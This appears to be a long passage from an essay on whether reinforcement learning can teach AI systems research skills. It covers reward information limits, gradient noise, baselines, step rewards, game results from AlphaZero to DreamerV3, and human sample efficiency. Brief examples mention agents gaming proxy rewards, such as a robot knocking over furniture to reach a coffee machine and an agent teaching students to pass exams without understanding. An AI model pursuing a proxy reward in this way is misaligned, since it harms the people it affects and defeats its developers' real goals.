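But RL on a base model can make a large difference with little information when it selects among things the model can already do. Twenty bits are enough to pick one option out of a million. Ord acknowledges a version of this point when he notes that whether an attempt succeeded is nearly always relevant to the task, while much of the information in internet text is worthless, such as the exact wording of a hasty comment on a discussion board. His figures are also upper limits, and a model may learn much less from either RL or pretraining.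 He still thinks the gap matters, because the size of large models relative to their training data suggests that they learn a good share of the information available in pretraining.

A more detailed reward can carry more information. A score stored as a 32-bit number could in principle carry 32 bits, although Ord doubts that a model could extract more than a few useful bits. The experiment by Li and colleagues gives his doubt some support, because scoring programs by the share of tests they passed did not improve the final result.

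Written feedback could carry far more information than a final score, because an error message is a string of tokens. How much the model learns from the message depends on how the training algorithm uses it. In the experiment by Gehring and colleagues, the message helped the model write its next program, but the update to the network still depended on one reward for the episode. A model that also learned to predict the error messages would get information from every token in them, as it does in pretraining. The same would apply to a scientist model that learned to predict the results of its experiments. So Ord's calculation is a serious objection to learning from final scores alone, but a much weaker one to learning from everything that happens during a long task.

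Ord thinks RL has succeeded so far because it teaches narrow skills in great depth, whereas pretraining gives breadth. DeepMind's early game-playing systems became superhuman at single Atari games, but training on one game usually made it harder to learn another. Ord expects that as developers spend more on RL, models will improve less on subjects they weren't trained on. The bit count alone doesn't establish this hypothesis, because a few bits about a general skill, such as checking one's own work, could help in many subjects.

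### Why long episodes make noisy lessons

The policy-gradient formula weights every action in an episode by the same total reward, R. If a chess program wins despite a blunder, the update makes the blunder more likely along with the good moves. These errors average out because blunders occur more often in lost games, but this takes many games.

Longer episodes have more noise to average out. Each step adds a random contribution to the sum in the formula, and because the random parts of different steps are uncorrelated, their variances add up. Wei and colleagues show that if the total reward lies between 0 and 1 and the average squared size of each step's contribution is at most C, the variance for an episode of T steps is at most C × T. Averaging over B episodes divides the variance by B. If the underlying gradient stays the same size, making episodes ten times as long may therefore require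 ten times as many of them for an equally accurate update, so the total experience could grow a hundredfold. In Cotra's framework, this would mean that H grows faster than the length of the task.

Wei and colleagues measured the gradient noise in two simulated control tasks, balancing a pendulum and making a two-legged robot run, with a reward only at the end of each episode. Their measure, the *noise scale*, is the number of episodes at which the noise in the averaged gradient is as large as the gradient itself. When they lengthened the episodes from 5 steps to 200, the noise scale rose from 13 to 533 for the pendulum and from 144 to 4,032 for the robot. These 41-fold and 28-fold increases are close to the 40-fold increase in length.

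Counting tokens makes the problem look worse than it is for language models, because the length that matters is closer to the number of real decisions. Many tokens in a chain of reasoning follow almost automatically from the ones before. When a model is nearly certain of the next token, ∇ log π is close to zero, so that token adds little noise. *Where Hindsight Credit Can Reside* (2026) discusses a related result: the policy's randomness at a given step limits how much information that step's action can carry about the outcome.

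### Value functions

The usual remedy is to replace R with the advantage, R − b(sₜ), where the forecast b is called a *baseline*. As Murphy explains, this leaves the average update unchanged, because the probabilities of all the actions must add up to 1, so pushing them all by the same amount has no net effect. But the baseline can reduce the noise considerably. If a model passes an easy problem nine times out of ten, subtracting a baseline of 0.9 gives +0.1 for a pass and −0.9 for a fail, so the less expected result has more weight in the update.

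The second network in the programming example supplied one kind of baseline, a *value function*. Because its forecast changes from step to step, it can also help with credit assignment. If the forecast chance of winning a chess game falls from 60% to 20% after one move, the learner can blame that move without waiting for the end of the game. But if the forecast is wrong, the learner gets a steadier signal that points in a slightly wrong direction. More episodes reduce noise but can't remove this bias.

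The group-comparison method, which takes less compute, uses the same baseline for every step of an attempt. This works less well as attempts get longer, because a learner that has already found the key document in a search is much more likely to succeed than it was at the start. *From Outcomes to Actions* (2026) reports that with many turns, this mismatch can grow until the fixed baseline leaves more noise than using no baseline.

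Wei and colleagues compared value functions with group comparison in more than 1,200 training runs. Value functions generally did better when there were few episodes per update, and group comparison caught up as the number grew. On the pendulum, group comparison overtook the value-function version that relied most heavily on forecasts at 4 episodes per update for 5-step tasks, 256 for 25-step tasks and 65,536 for 200-step tasks. They also trained a 4-billion-parameter language model to do command-line tasks. A value function with 128 episodes per update matched group comparison with 512, in about a quarter of the computing time. With 2,048 episodes per update, the two methods performed equally well, and group comparison took less computing time.

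A fourfold saving is useful but tiny compared with the exponential amount of exploration required. It also came from a favourable setup in which the value function, unlike the model, was given the grading tests and the target result. Nobody has these for an open research question. A value function also can learn to predict success only if some attempts succeed.

### Rewards for single steps

Rewarding each correct step stops the number of tries from growing exponentially with the number of steps. If a lock with A options at each of L steps clicks after every right choice, the learner can solve one step at a time and needs at most A × L tries instead of about A^L. With ten options and 20 steps, that is 200 tries instead of 10²⁰. Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu prove a similar result for their language-model setting, where checking the response after each token cuts the worst-case number of checks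 from about k^N to about N × k.

Some experimental evidence suggests that people can provide useful feedback of this kind. In *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), researchers trained models to judge solutions to mathematics problems and used them to choose the best of 500 attempts. Judges trained on labels for each step chose better than judges trained on final outcomes, at every amount of data the researchers tried. The experiment tested how well the judges chose among finished solutions, so it doesn't show how much step-level rewards would speed up RL.

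*Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (2025) proves that, when the data already cover the good solutions adequately, learning from outcomes needs no more data than learning from steps, apart from factors that grow polynomially with the length of the task. The exponential gap that Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu found arises when the base model almost never produces those solutions. The two results are therefore compatible, and together they imply that step-level rewards are most valuable when the learner can't yet finish the task at all.

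Unfortunately, that is also when they are hardest to get. A developer can estimate the value of a half-finished solution without human labels by letting the model complete it many times and counting how many completions pass. If every completion fails, the count is zero whether the beginning was good or bad, so someone has to judge the step directly. Cotra saw the same difficulty in original research.

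### Real tasks compared with the worst case

RL often succeeds on tasks that look impossible under the worst-case formula. Laidlaw and colleagues studied why in 155 short game environments, 67 of them based on Atari games. They chose environments in which the same action in a given state always has the same effect, and computed every reachable state, up to tens of millions per game. This let them compare the theoretical predictions with how long two standard RL algorithms took.

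In 104 of the 155 environments, a player could find the best policy from purely random play. For each possible next action, the player takes it and finishes the game at random many times, then picks the action with the best average score. PPO, one of the two algorithms tested, solved 80 of these 104 environments but only 15 of the other 51.

Laidlaw and colleagues turned this observation into a measure of difficulty, the *effective horizon*. It has a similar name to Cotra's effective horizon length, but it is a different quantity. Imagine a player who tries every sequence of the next k actions and follows each with m random completions. The effective horizon is the smallest value of

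k + log_A m

that lets the player find the best policy with even odds, where A is again the number of actions. The total number of steps this takes is T² × A^H, with H now standing for the effective horizon. The full length T has moved out of the exponent.

For the first 50 steps of the Atari game Freeway, played with three actions, the worst-case formula gives an estimate of about 10²⁵ steps of experience. The effective horizon is at most 10.2, which lowers the estimate to about 200 million. Both RL algorithms needed fewer than 1.5 million. Across all the environments, the effective-horizon estimate was typically within a factor of about 30 of what PPO needed, while the worst-case formula was typically off by a factor of 70 billion.

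A late reward does not necessarily make the effective horizon long. If every good action adds a point and the player sees the total only at the end, the horizon stays short, because random games with more good actions score higher on average. The lock is hard because a sequence with 19 correct choices out of 20 scores the same as one with none. This suggests that Cotra's worry about long waits for feedback is most serious where partial success does not raise the score.

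Research may not be like Freeway, though. People design games to be playable, and few would play a game in which beginners never scored. The study also covered only environments with small sets of actions and no randomness, and the measure ignores *generalisation*, the ability to apply what worked in one situation to similar ones.

Laidlaw and colleagues also calculated effective horizons with pretrained policies in place of the random player, and these horizons predicted fairly well how much pretraining would speed up RL. For research, this suggests asking whether a current model that attempts a project many times from each of two starting points would get better results on average from the better one. That question is more practical than whether random actions ever lead to a discovery. If the answer is yes, RL has something to learn from even when most attempts are poor.

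### What the theorems rule out

No method can learn every long task from pass/fail rewards in a feasible number of tries. If a lock has 42 steps with ten options at each, random search takes about 10⁴² tries to open it. Even at one FLOP per try, that exceeds the 10⁴¹ FLOP in Cotra's evolution estimate. A thousandfold increase in computing power would allow only three more steps. Training a blank network on a long task with no sign of partial success is therefore infeasible with any realistic amount of computing power.

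The amount of information in the rewards also limits what a model can learn from them. Suppose a developer ran a thousand year-long research projects and scored each as a success or a failure. The scores would contain at most 1,000 bits, about as much as one sentence of plain text, which is too little to learn a science from. They might still improve the judgement of a model that had already learned the science by reading, and the model could learn much more from the data it collected during the projects.

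The theorems can't show how closely research resembles the lock. Scientific projects usually give some signs of progress, but these can mislead for years. Most of the bounds also depend on the base model's chance of success, which the theorems don't supply. Karnofsky's premise that enough tries would teach the key tasks is easy to defend if "enough" has no limit, because random search eventually finds any solution that a reliable check can recognise. The mathematics doesn't determine whether a given model would need thousands of tries for a given kind of research, or more than anyone could ever run.

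## Learning from nothing in games and simulators

Most of the evidence that trial and error can teach an untrained network a difficult skill comes from games. Since 2017, RL programs have reached superhuman strength at Go and chess, beaten the world champions at a team video game and found diamonds in Minecraft, all without training on human play. But they learned in software that was fast, exact and easy to restart. How far their success carries over to research depends on how much it relied on those conditions.

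### Go, chess and shogi

AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat a world champion at Go in 2016, first learned from millions of moves by human experts. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, used no human games. It started with random moves and played itself 4.9 million times in three days, according to Discover's *The AI That Dominated Humans in Go Is Already Obsolete*. *Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge* reports that it then beat the earlier AlphaGo 100 games to 0.

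Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, extended the method to chess and to shogi, the Japanese relative of chess. Their program, AlphaZero, has a network that takes a board position and produces a probability for each move, p, and a forecast of the result, v. Before each move, a tree search runs 800 simulations along promising lines of play. The search produces a second set of move probabilities, π, which are usually better than the network's own because they take the likely replies into account. When the game ends, the result z is +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. Training adjusts the network to reduce

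(z − v)² − π · log p

along with a small penalty on large parameters. The first term improves the forecast, and the second makes the network's move probabilities more like those from the search.

The network therefore gets a correction for every move, in addition to the result of the game. In effect it learns to imitate the search, which plays better than the network alone and improves as the network does. This avoids much of the credit-assignment problem, but it works only because DeepMind gave AlphaZero the exact rules, which let the search calculate the position each move would lead to and who had won.

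AlphaZero played 44 million training games of chess in nine hours, with 5,000 specialised chips generating the games. A person playing hour-long games around the clock would need about 5,000 years to play as many. If games averaged 80 moves, AlphaZero's searches during training totalled nearly 3 trillion simulations. In a 100-game match against Stockfish, a champion chess program, AlphaZero won 28 games, drew 72 and lost none. It also beat the champion shogi program Elmo, with 90 wins, two draws and eight losses.

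Another advantage of self-play was that the opponent was always about as good as the learner. An untrained network playing Stockfish would lose nearly every game and learn almost nothing from the results. Against a copy of itself, it wins about half of the games that have a winner, so each of those results carries close to one bit of information. The opponent improves as the learner does, so nobody has to design a series of increasingly hard lessons.

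### Dota 2

Dota 2 is a video game in which two teams of five try to destroy each other's base. Players see only the parts of the map near their own units and buildings, and a game lasts about 45 minutes. OpenAI's program, OpenAI Five, made roughly 20,000 decisions per game. In April 2019 it beat the reigning world champions, Team OG, by two games to none (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning*, 2019). It then won 99.4% of 7,257 games against the public, although in 3,140 of its wins the opponents quit early.

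OpenAI Five learned Dota by a policy-gradient method, without tree search or human games. It played the latest version of itself in 80% of its games and older versions in the rest. The training system processed about 2 million frames of play every 2 seconds, which adds up to tens of thousands of years of Dota over 180 days. Training took about 7 × 10²² FLOP, less than GPT-3's did.

People helped in several ways, though. The team wrote a reward function that counted events such as dying and collecting resources as well as winning, and found these extra signals important for successful training. Hand-written rules set the order in which characters bought items and gained abilities. The program received about 16,000 numbers describing the game at each step, so it did not have to learn to read the screen. It also played with only 17 of the game's 117 characters.

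The team also tested how well the program could learn from delayed rewards. The trained agent gave weight to rewards over about the next three minutes. When the researchers extended this period to between 6 and 12 minutes and continued training, the agent won more often. So an agent trained with a policy gradient can learn from rewards that come thousands of decisions later, at least when it already plays well. The experiment doesn't show that a beginner could do the same.

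OpenAI's original training run took ten months, during which the team kept changing the game version, the reward and the network. A second run that used the final settings from the start took two months and about 20% of the computation, and its agent beat the original in more than 98% of games. A project's first success can thus take several times more computation than the training requires, because the developers are still working out how to set up the task.

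Berner and colleagues hypothesised only that their methods could solve any continuous contest between two teams in which one side's gain is the other's loss, provided that hundreds of thousands of copies of the contest can run at once. Scientific research is not a contest of this kind, and it cannot be run in parallel on that scale.

### StarCraft II

DeepMind's AlphaStar, which played the strategy game StarCraft II, relied much more on people. A StarCraft player controls hundreds of units and has to build an economy and an army before serious fighting starts. DeepMind first trained the network to predict what human players did. *AI in Human-computer Gaming* (2021) reports that the training data was 971,000 recorded games by players in the top 22%.

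Google DeepMind (2019) reported that imitation alone produced a player that beat the game's built-in "Elite" opponent, which is around gold level for a human player, in 95% of games. DeepMind then improved it with RL in a "league" of agents. Plain self-play can cycle among strategies that beat one another as in rock, paper, scissors, so the league included agents that trained to find weaknesses in the main ones. The league ran for 14 days, and each agent played the equivalent of up to 200 years. The final version ranked above 99.8% of active players, according to Google DeepMind (2019).

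Human games remained useful after the first stage. DeepMind conditioned the training on statistics from human games for decisions such as what order to construct buildings in. OpenAI had used hand-written rules for similar decisions in Dota. Both teams found it useful to give their programs human knowledge about early choices whose benefits appear much later.

*AI and Wargaming* (2020) notes that RL alone learned to play StarCraft at a high level, but that only training that began with human demonstrations reached Grandmaster, the top rank. This is the clearest evidence from these games against RL that starts from a blank network, though a longer run or a better algorithm might have closed the gap. In Go, however, AlphaGo Zero did better without human games than AlphaGo did with them, so human examples evidently matter more in some tasks than in others. A likely reason is that random moves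 in Go always lead to a finished game with a winner, while random commands in StarCraft will hardly ever build a working economy.

### Montezuma's Revenge and Go-Explore

Ordinary exploration failed completely in some much simpler games. In Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game from the 1980s, the player explores underground rooms, avoids traps and collects keys. The player must make a long series of correct moves before scoring any points. DeepMind's deep Q-network (2015), which learned dozens of Atari games by occasionally trying a random action, scored zero in this one.

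Later methods rewarded the learner for reaching unfamiliar situations, which helped, but the learner still had trouble. Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues (2020) give two explanations in *First return, then explore*. The learner may lose track of a promising place it found earlier (*detachment*), or it may know of the place but fail to get back because the random actions it uses to explore take it off course (*derailment*).

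Their algorithm, Go-Explore, keeps an archive of the situations it has reached and the best route to each. It picks a situation, returns to it without exploring on the way, and takes up to 100 random actions from there. It adds any new situations to the archive.

Resuming from earlier progress can save a learner many tries. Suppose a route has five obstacles and random actions have a 1% chance of getting past each one. A learner that starts over after every failure will clear all five about once in 10 billion tries. A learner that can resume after the last obstacle it cleared needs about 100 tries for each, or 500 in total.

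Go-Explore averaged 43,791 points on Montezuma's Revenge, compared with a previous best of 11,618 and a human average of 4,753. It slightly exceeded the human average on Pitfall, a similar game on which earlier algorithms had scored no points under the same test conditions. When given extra information about Montezuma's Revenge, it averaged 1.7 million points on that game, more than the human world record of 1.2 million.

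It needed a lot of help to do this. The program returned to a situation by reloading a saved state of the simulator. The first version, in *Go-Explore* (2019), also removed randomness from the game while it searched for a solution. A route found this way may fail when the game behaves slightly differently, so a second stage of training had to turn the routes into a policy that could cope with randomness. For the highest scores, the researchers also wrote small programs to identify the level, the room, the character's position and the keys the character held.

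Reloading saved states helped a great deal but was not essential. Another version learned to return to earlier situations without reloading them. It still used the hand-written features, and it scored 97,728.

The group found the same pattern in a simulated task where a robot had to put an object on a particular shelf and was rewarded only on success. PPO, a standard RL algorithm, received no reward in a billion frames. Go-Explore found ways to reach all four shelves, and the final policies succeeded in 99% of trials. Here too, Go-Explore reloaded saved states and used hand-chosen features, such as whether the robot was holding the object.

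Go-Explore works when reaching somewhere new is a reasonable sign of progress, as it is in a maze of rooms. Novelty would not be a useful sign in the combination lock, where every wrong sequence is new and none is closer to the answer. Research lies in between. A new experimental technique may open up a field, but it is also easy to generate endless hypotheses that nobody has proposed because they are useless.

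### Diamonds in Minecraft

Minecraft's world is different in every game. To get a diamond, a player has to gather wood, make tools, use them to mine better materials, and make better tools from those. Experienced players take about 20 minutes. OpenAI's earlier program VPT got a diamond after learning from human play and then training with RL, using 720 processors for nine days.

Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2023), in *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models*, did it without human examples, on one processor in nine days. *Nature* published the paper in 2025 as *Mastering diverse control tasks through world models*. Their program, DreamerV3, learns a *world model*, a network that predicts what the program will observe and what reward it will get after each action. A second network learns to choose actions, and a third learns to predict future rewards. Both learn mostly from 16-step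 sequences that the world model generates, so each stretch of real play can support a lot of practice.

In the DreamerV3 experiments on Minecraft, every agent found at least one diamond within 100 million steps of training, though not necessarily one in every game. At 20 steps per second, 100 million steps is about 58 days of play. OpenAI Five and AlphaStar used far more, but the tasks are too different for a fair comparison of the algorithms.

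DreamerV3 learned most of what it knew by predicting its surroundings. When the researchers stopped rewards from shaping its world model on a set of test tasks, it still did fairly well. It did much worse when they stopped the world model from learning by reconstructing observations. These results support the earlier point that an agent can get far more information from everything it observes than from its rewards alone.

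DreamerV3 still had some help in Minecraft. It could earn rewards for 12 items on the path to a diamond, including tools it would need later, so it didn't have to discover the whole sequence before receiving any reward. The researchers also made blocks easier to break, because a policy that picks its actions partly at random rarely holds a key down for long enough.

### What games offer that research may not

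All these programs practised in cheap, fast simulations. In research, such practice is possible mainly where the work happens inside a computer, as in formal mathematics, programming and some kinds of engineering design. It is rarely possible for laboratory work. If each experiment takes a week and a thousand laboratories each run one at a time, 44 million experiments will take more than 800 years.

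Better simulations could reduce this time, but their accuracy also matters. Chess is fully defined by its rules, so an agent can learn everything about playing it from a program that implements them. A simulated cell contains only what biologists know or assume about cells. An agent might discover a surprising consequence of those assumptions, such as a promising combination of drugs, but only a real experiment can show whether an assumption is wrong. A simulation doesn't have to match reality in every detail. For example, OpenAI's robot hand learned to turn a Rubik's cube in randomised simulations before doing it with a real one. That worked because the engineers had a rough idea of how reality might differ from their simulation, but at the frontier of a science, often nobody has such an idea.

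Games also have exact rewards. Software can determine who won a chess game, and a proof checker can determine with similar certainty whether a formal proof is valid. Some laboratory results are easy to measure too, such as how strongly a molecule binds to a protein. The value of a research question or a new theory is much harder to score, and people may not agree on it for years. A substitute score can also mislead. Ecoffet and colleagues describe a household robot rewarded for moving closer to a coffee machine. The robot may walk into a dead end, or knock over furniture to take the shortest path.

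A developer can also restart a game from the beginning as often as needed. Computer-based research has the same advantage, since a developer can restore the files and let a thousand copies of a model try the same problem. A chemist can repeat an experiment, but needs fresh materials and time. A clinical trial or an economic policy changes the people it affects, and nobody can restore them to their earlier condition. *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (2025) presents Dreamer 4, a successor to DreamerV3, and gives similar reasons for training its Minecraft agent on a fixed set of recorded experience. On physical robots, it is hard to keep a half-trained policy safe, reset the scene and supply rewards in real time.

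Scientific research also lacks an opponent of matching strength. Unsolved problems do not come sorted by difficulty, and a beginner may fail at all of them. One copy of a model could invent problems for another to solve, and in mathematics a proof checker could verify the solutions. In other fields, the two copies might agree on the same mistake. Montezuma's Revenge and Minecraft have no matched opponent either, and learning them required breaking the task into smaller steps, with an archive of places reached in Montezuma's Revenge and rewards for intermediate items in Minecraft. A research programme would need a similar way to divide up its problems.

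Mathematics and programming are therefore much more like the games where RL has succeeded than experimental science is. An RL system might become excellent at proving theorems long before it could learn biology by the same method. Even in mathematics, the checker tests only whether a proof is correct, not whether the theorem was worth proving.

### From games to all of intelligence

*Reward is Enough* (2021), by David Silver, Satinder Singh, Doina Precup and Richard Sutton, makes the most ambitious claim for RL. Silver led DeepMind's work on AlphaGo and AlphaZero, and Sutton helped found the field.

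"Reward is Enough" starts from the premise that pursuing even a simple goal in a complicated world requires many abilities. A squirrel that needs food has to recognise nuts, move around, remember where it buried them and deal with other squirrels. The paper therefore argues that we can understand perception, memory, social skill and even language as ways of getting reward, and that none of them needs a separate goal. It conjectures that a sufficiently powerful RL agent in a sufficiently rich environment would develop such abilities in practice, and that this could lead to artificial general intelligence.

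A sceptic about RL could accept the premise about the squirrel, since natural selection did produce animals with many abilities by rewarding survival and reproduction. The disagreement is about the conjecture, which depends heavily on the qualifier "sufficiently powerful". The paper doesn't guarantee sample efficiency, so its conjecture, like Karnofsky's premise, could be true even if the necessary experience were far more than anyone could supply.

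Vamplew and colleagues raise another objection in *Scalar Reward Is Not Enough* (2022), arguing that a single number is a poor way to represent several conflicting goals. *Reward is Enough* already argues that one number can be a weighted combination of many goals. That works if someone can choose the weights. For research, they would have to decide in advance how much to value originality compared with reliability, or a quick result compared with a deep one.

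DeepMind trained a separate AlphaZero network for each game, and becoming superhuman at chess gave the chess network no ability to do anything else. Silver and his co-authors would say that a narrow environment only calls for narrow skills and that a richer one would demand more. This is a fair reply, but it makes the simulation problem worse. Go, chess and shogi take little compute to simulate partly because they leave out almost everything in the world, and a richer environment would have to include much more of it.

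Silver and Sutton's later essay, *The Era of Experience* (2025), argues that human data will run out as a source of improvement, because language models have already learned from much of the best human writing, which doesn't contain discoveries that nobody has made. It argues that experience has no such limit, because a better agent generates better data by acting in the world. The essay adds that rewards can come from measurable effects, such as a student's exam results or a patient's heart rate, so a person does not have to judge each action in advance. It also predicts that agents will learn continuously over months or years, which will let them pursue distant goals.

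Silver and Sutton predict that AI systems will come to improve mainly through experience, which will eventually far exceed the human data behind today's systems, according to The Decoder's *Deepmind veteran David Silver raises $1B seed round to build superintelligence*. The article describes world models as central to their vision, because an agent with an internal simulation can predict the effects of its actions before taking them.

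Results in games only partly support the premise about human data. AlphaGo Zero overtook its predecessor by dropping human examples, whereas AlphaStar needed them to reach the top rank. These results are consistent if human data is useful early in training but not enough on its own. In that case, the essay's prediction could still be right, because experience could become the main source of improvement for a model first trained on human text. But it would not support building intelligence from an untrained network.

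Rewards based on measurable effects also have problems. An agent that maximises exam results might teach students to pass exams without understanding the subject. Silver and Sutton suggest that people's feedback could help determine which measurements count and how much. This would catch some mistakes, but it would bring back the human judgement they hoped to rely on less. And for a scientific theory, even experts may not know for years which measurements were right.

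World models are the best answer to the objection that real experience is slow, because they let an agent practise many times on what it has learned from each real event. DreamerV3 shows that this works, but it still needed 100 million steps in a simulated world. A world model also contains little information about situations its agent has never encountered. A scientist's most valuable experiments are often the ones whose results nobody can predict, so these are the hardest to replace with imagined ones.

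### Ineffable Intelligence and Oak Lab

Investors have put a lot of money behind these ideas. Silver left DeepMind and founded Ineffable Intelligence in London. Kahn (2026) reports in *Ineffable Intelligence adds 6 "cofounders," hiring from Google DeepMind and InstaDeep* that the company raised $1.1 billion in April 2026 at a $5 billion valuation, which he describes as the largest seed investment ever made in Europe. Three of the six "cofounders" who had joined by September had worked with Silver on AlphaStar.

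Silver thinks language models are fundamentally limited because they are built on human knowledge, according to The Decoder's *Google Deepmind pioneer David Silver departs to found AI startup*. He wants to build an "endlessly learning superintelligence that self-discovers the foundations of all knowledge". In June 2026 his startup, which had no product yet, chose Google Cloud to supply its computing power. In *AlphaGo's David Silver puts his superintelligence bet on Google Cloud*, Stanciuc (2026) says the deal drew attention because of Silver's record. The funding shows that investors take the approach seriously, but a result outside games would be much stronger evidence for it.

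Sutton has founded a separate company, Oak Lab, with his former student Khurram Javed. They too want agents that learn continuously from their own experience, but they are sceptical of artificial substitutes for it. According to *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, a podcast from the venture capital firm Sequoia Capital, they consider synthetic data "a big mistake". Their "big world hypothesis" is that the world is vastly more complex than any agent or simulator, so an agent's picture of it will always be approximate and need constant updating.

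This doesn't rule out the world models described in *The Era of Experience*, because an agent can keep correcting them as it learns. It is a more serious objection to training an agent in a fixed simulation and expecting it to understand the outside world. If Ineffable relies on such simulations, as Silver's earlier programs did, its agents could make an enormous number of attempts, like AlphaZero, but they would learn about reality only to the extent that the simulations were accurate.

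Oak Lab's approach avoids that limit, but an agent that learns from the real world cannot play 44 million games in nine hours, so it has to learn much more from each experience. Sutton says one obstacle, the tendency of neural networks to lose old skills as they learn new ones, is "totally curable". Curing it would let an agent keep what it had learned, but would not by itself reduce the number of tries needed to learn something new. Oak Lab's progress will depend heavily on sample efficiency, whereas a company that trains in simulation can make up for inefficient learning with more computing power, at least on problems it knows how to simulate.

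## How many tries people need and how many machines need

An agent can learn from the real world only if it learns a lot from each try, and people are the usual standard for this. A beginner picks up a video game in minutes, whereas OpenAI Five played tens of thousands of years of Dota. But people who make such comparisons often confuse the claim that training a machine takes far more experience than a person ever gets with the claim that a trained machine adapts slowly to a new task. If only the first is true, developers need that enormous amount of experience only once, and the finished system can then learn a new job about as quickly as a person. If the second is also true, every new research problem will need its own long series of tries.

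It is also hard to compare people and machines fairly. Adults who try an unfamiliar game have spent years looking at objects, moving around and playing other games, and their brains evolved over hundreds of millions of years. An untrained network has to learn to see before it can learn to play. Its hours of practice therefore include all of its training, while the person's minutes include only the time needed to adapt existing skills to a new game.

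### People and programs on the same Atari games

Researchers usually report Atari results on a scale where random play scores 0% and a professional games tester scores 100%. Google Research's *From Pixels to Actions* gives the formula:

100 × (program's score − random score) / (tester's score − random score)

For *Human Learning in Atari* (2017), Tsividis, Pouncy and colleagues recruited people online to play one of four games for at least 15 minutes. The players had never tried the game and were told only which keys to use. They beat random play within the first minute. In three of the four games they reached the tester's level within 15 minutes, although the tester had practised for two hours. Within a few minutes they passed the scores that DDQN, an improved version of DeepMind's deep Q-network, reached after 46 and 115 hours. In Frostbite and Venture, which the researchers had picked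 because people do well at them, players beat DDQN even after its full 920 hours. The comparison with the tester somewhat favours the players, because the study counted each player's best score so far, while the tester's level is an average over many games.

The group then investigated why people learn so quickly. In Frostbite, players who first read the instruction manual averaged 1,848 points in their first game. Those who first watched someone else play for about 90 seconds averaged 1,144, and those who did neither averaged 356. Copying can't explain why the manual helped, though it might explain why watching did. Tsividis and colleagues therefore suggest that people build a model of how the game works and use it to plan. An untrained network can't read the manual, so it has to learn what the manual says by playing.

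### Two hours of practice

Later researchers gave programs roughly the same two hours that the tester had. In the Atari 100k test, an untrained network learns each of 26 games separately, with 100,000 steps of play per game. Part of the early gap came from how researchers ran their programs. *Importance of using appropriate baselines for evaluation of data-efficiency* (2020) reports that an existing method could match its published results in some games, such as Pong and Hero, with 5% to 10% of the usual data.

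Ye, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Mastering Atari Games with Limited Data*, presented the first program to beat the tester's level on average in this test. Their EfficientZero learns a model of the game and runs a tree search inside it, as its predecessor MuZero did. They made three changes to MuZero:

- MuZero's model learned only from rewards, value forecasts and search results, which gave it too little to go on when data was scarce. EfficientZero also predicts the network's internal description of the next screen, a list of at least a few hundred numbers, and checks it against the screen that follows. Each step of play therefore provides hundreds of corrections.
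- It forecasts the total reward over several steps instead of the reward at each step. In Pong, it is hard to say exactly when a missed ball will cost a point but easy to say that it soon will.
- It learns from stored games that earlier, weaker versions of itself played, and uses its model to work out what those positions are worth to the current version.

EfficientZero had a mean score of 194.3% on the human tester's scale and a median of 109.0%. DeepMind's original deep Q-network had a mean of 220% and a median of 96%, but used 500 times as much data.

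*Bigger, Better, Faster* (2023) presents a program, BBF, that got comparable results without tree search. Murphy ranks the larger network first among BBF's changes, followed by more updates to the network for each new observation, which are possible because the program stores and replays its experience. So many updates on so little data make a network less able to learn, so BBF also periodically resets part of it. BBF begins by giving weight to rewards over roughly the next 33 steps and gradually extends this to about 333. The larger network helped only in combination with the other changes. When the researchers enlarged the network of an earlier program, SR-SPR, its scores did not improve in the same way. *Sample-Efficient Ensemble Reinforcement Learning at Scale* (2026) likewise notes that size alone was not enough.

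Scores varied widely around these averages. BBF scored about 714% on the human scale in Boxing but 14% in Alien. It beat the human score in 12 of the 26 games, and EfficientZero did so in 14. Two hours is also generous, since the online players often needed less than 15 minutes.

Still, these results weaken the claim that RL needs hundreds of times more experience than people do. In about half of these games, a program with no prior training can match a person who has practised for the same time, by using more computation on each piece of experience. This would be useful in laboratory science, where tries are scarcer than computing power. But the programs learned one narrow game at a time, so their success is little evidence of whether a trained system can adapt to a different game.

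### Taking away what people know

Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2018), in *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games*, measured how much people's speed depends on what they already know. They built a game in which a character climbs ladders, avoids spikes and an enemy, picks up a key and opens a door. They then changed its appearance and left the rules alone. A different group of 120 people played each version:

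| What the researchers changed | Average minutes to finish | Average deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.8 | 3.3 |
| Objects became plain coloured blocks | 4.3 | 11.1 |
| Pictures misled, with fire for a ladder and ice cream for spikes | 6.1 | 13.7 |
| Decoy blocks hid which blocks were real objects | 7.7 | 20.2 |
| Empty space looked like platforms and ladders | 4.7 | 10.7 |
| The same, and no two platforms or ladders looked alike | 7.6 | 14.8 |
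| All of these visual clues disappeared | 20 | 40 |

Without any of the clues, people took 11 times as long and moved around almost at random. Many gave up, and the researchers had to raise the pay to keep others playing. If the slowest players were the ones who left, the true slowdown was larger.

General knowledge helped more than specific knowledge. Players managed fairly well without recognising a key, but did much worse when they couldn't tell which things on the screen were objects worth investigating. Tsividis and colleagues had found that blurring the birds and fish in Frostbite made no significant difference to people's first scores. The two results are reasonably consistent, because players could still see the blurred shapes as objects, and knowing about real birds doesn't help much in a game where birds push the player around.

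The full game was too hard for RL programs of the time, so the researchers tested one on a smaller game. It took about 4 million actions, compared with about 3,000 for people. Hiding what the objects were, where they were or what the player could stand on made no significant difference to the program, because it started without any such knowledge. Making the platforms look different from one another nearly doubled the number of actions it needed, probably because its type of network treats similar-looking patches of the screen alike.

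From these figures we can roughly estimate how much of the gap prior knowledge explains. If people had slowed down elevenfold in the smaller game too, they would have needed about 33,000 actions, still about 120 times fewer than the program. Some of that remaining gap must come from prior knowledge too, since the players could still see, knew which way things fall, understood the arrow keys and expected the game to have a goal. Better algorithms could also close some of the gap, since the program was a 2017 design. We therefore can't tell from this experiment how much better people are at learning itself.

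Prior knowledge can also mislead. In another small game, people assumed a princess was the goal, walked straight to her, and ended the game without finding the hidden rewards. A program that moved at random collected almost four times as much reward. Researchers could make a similar mistake when everyone in their field shares an assumption about where the answer must be.

### Building the knowledge into a program

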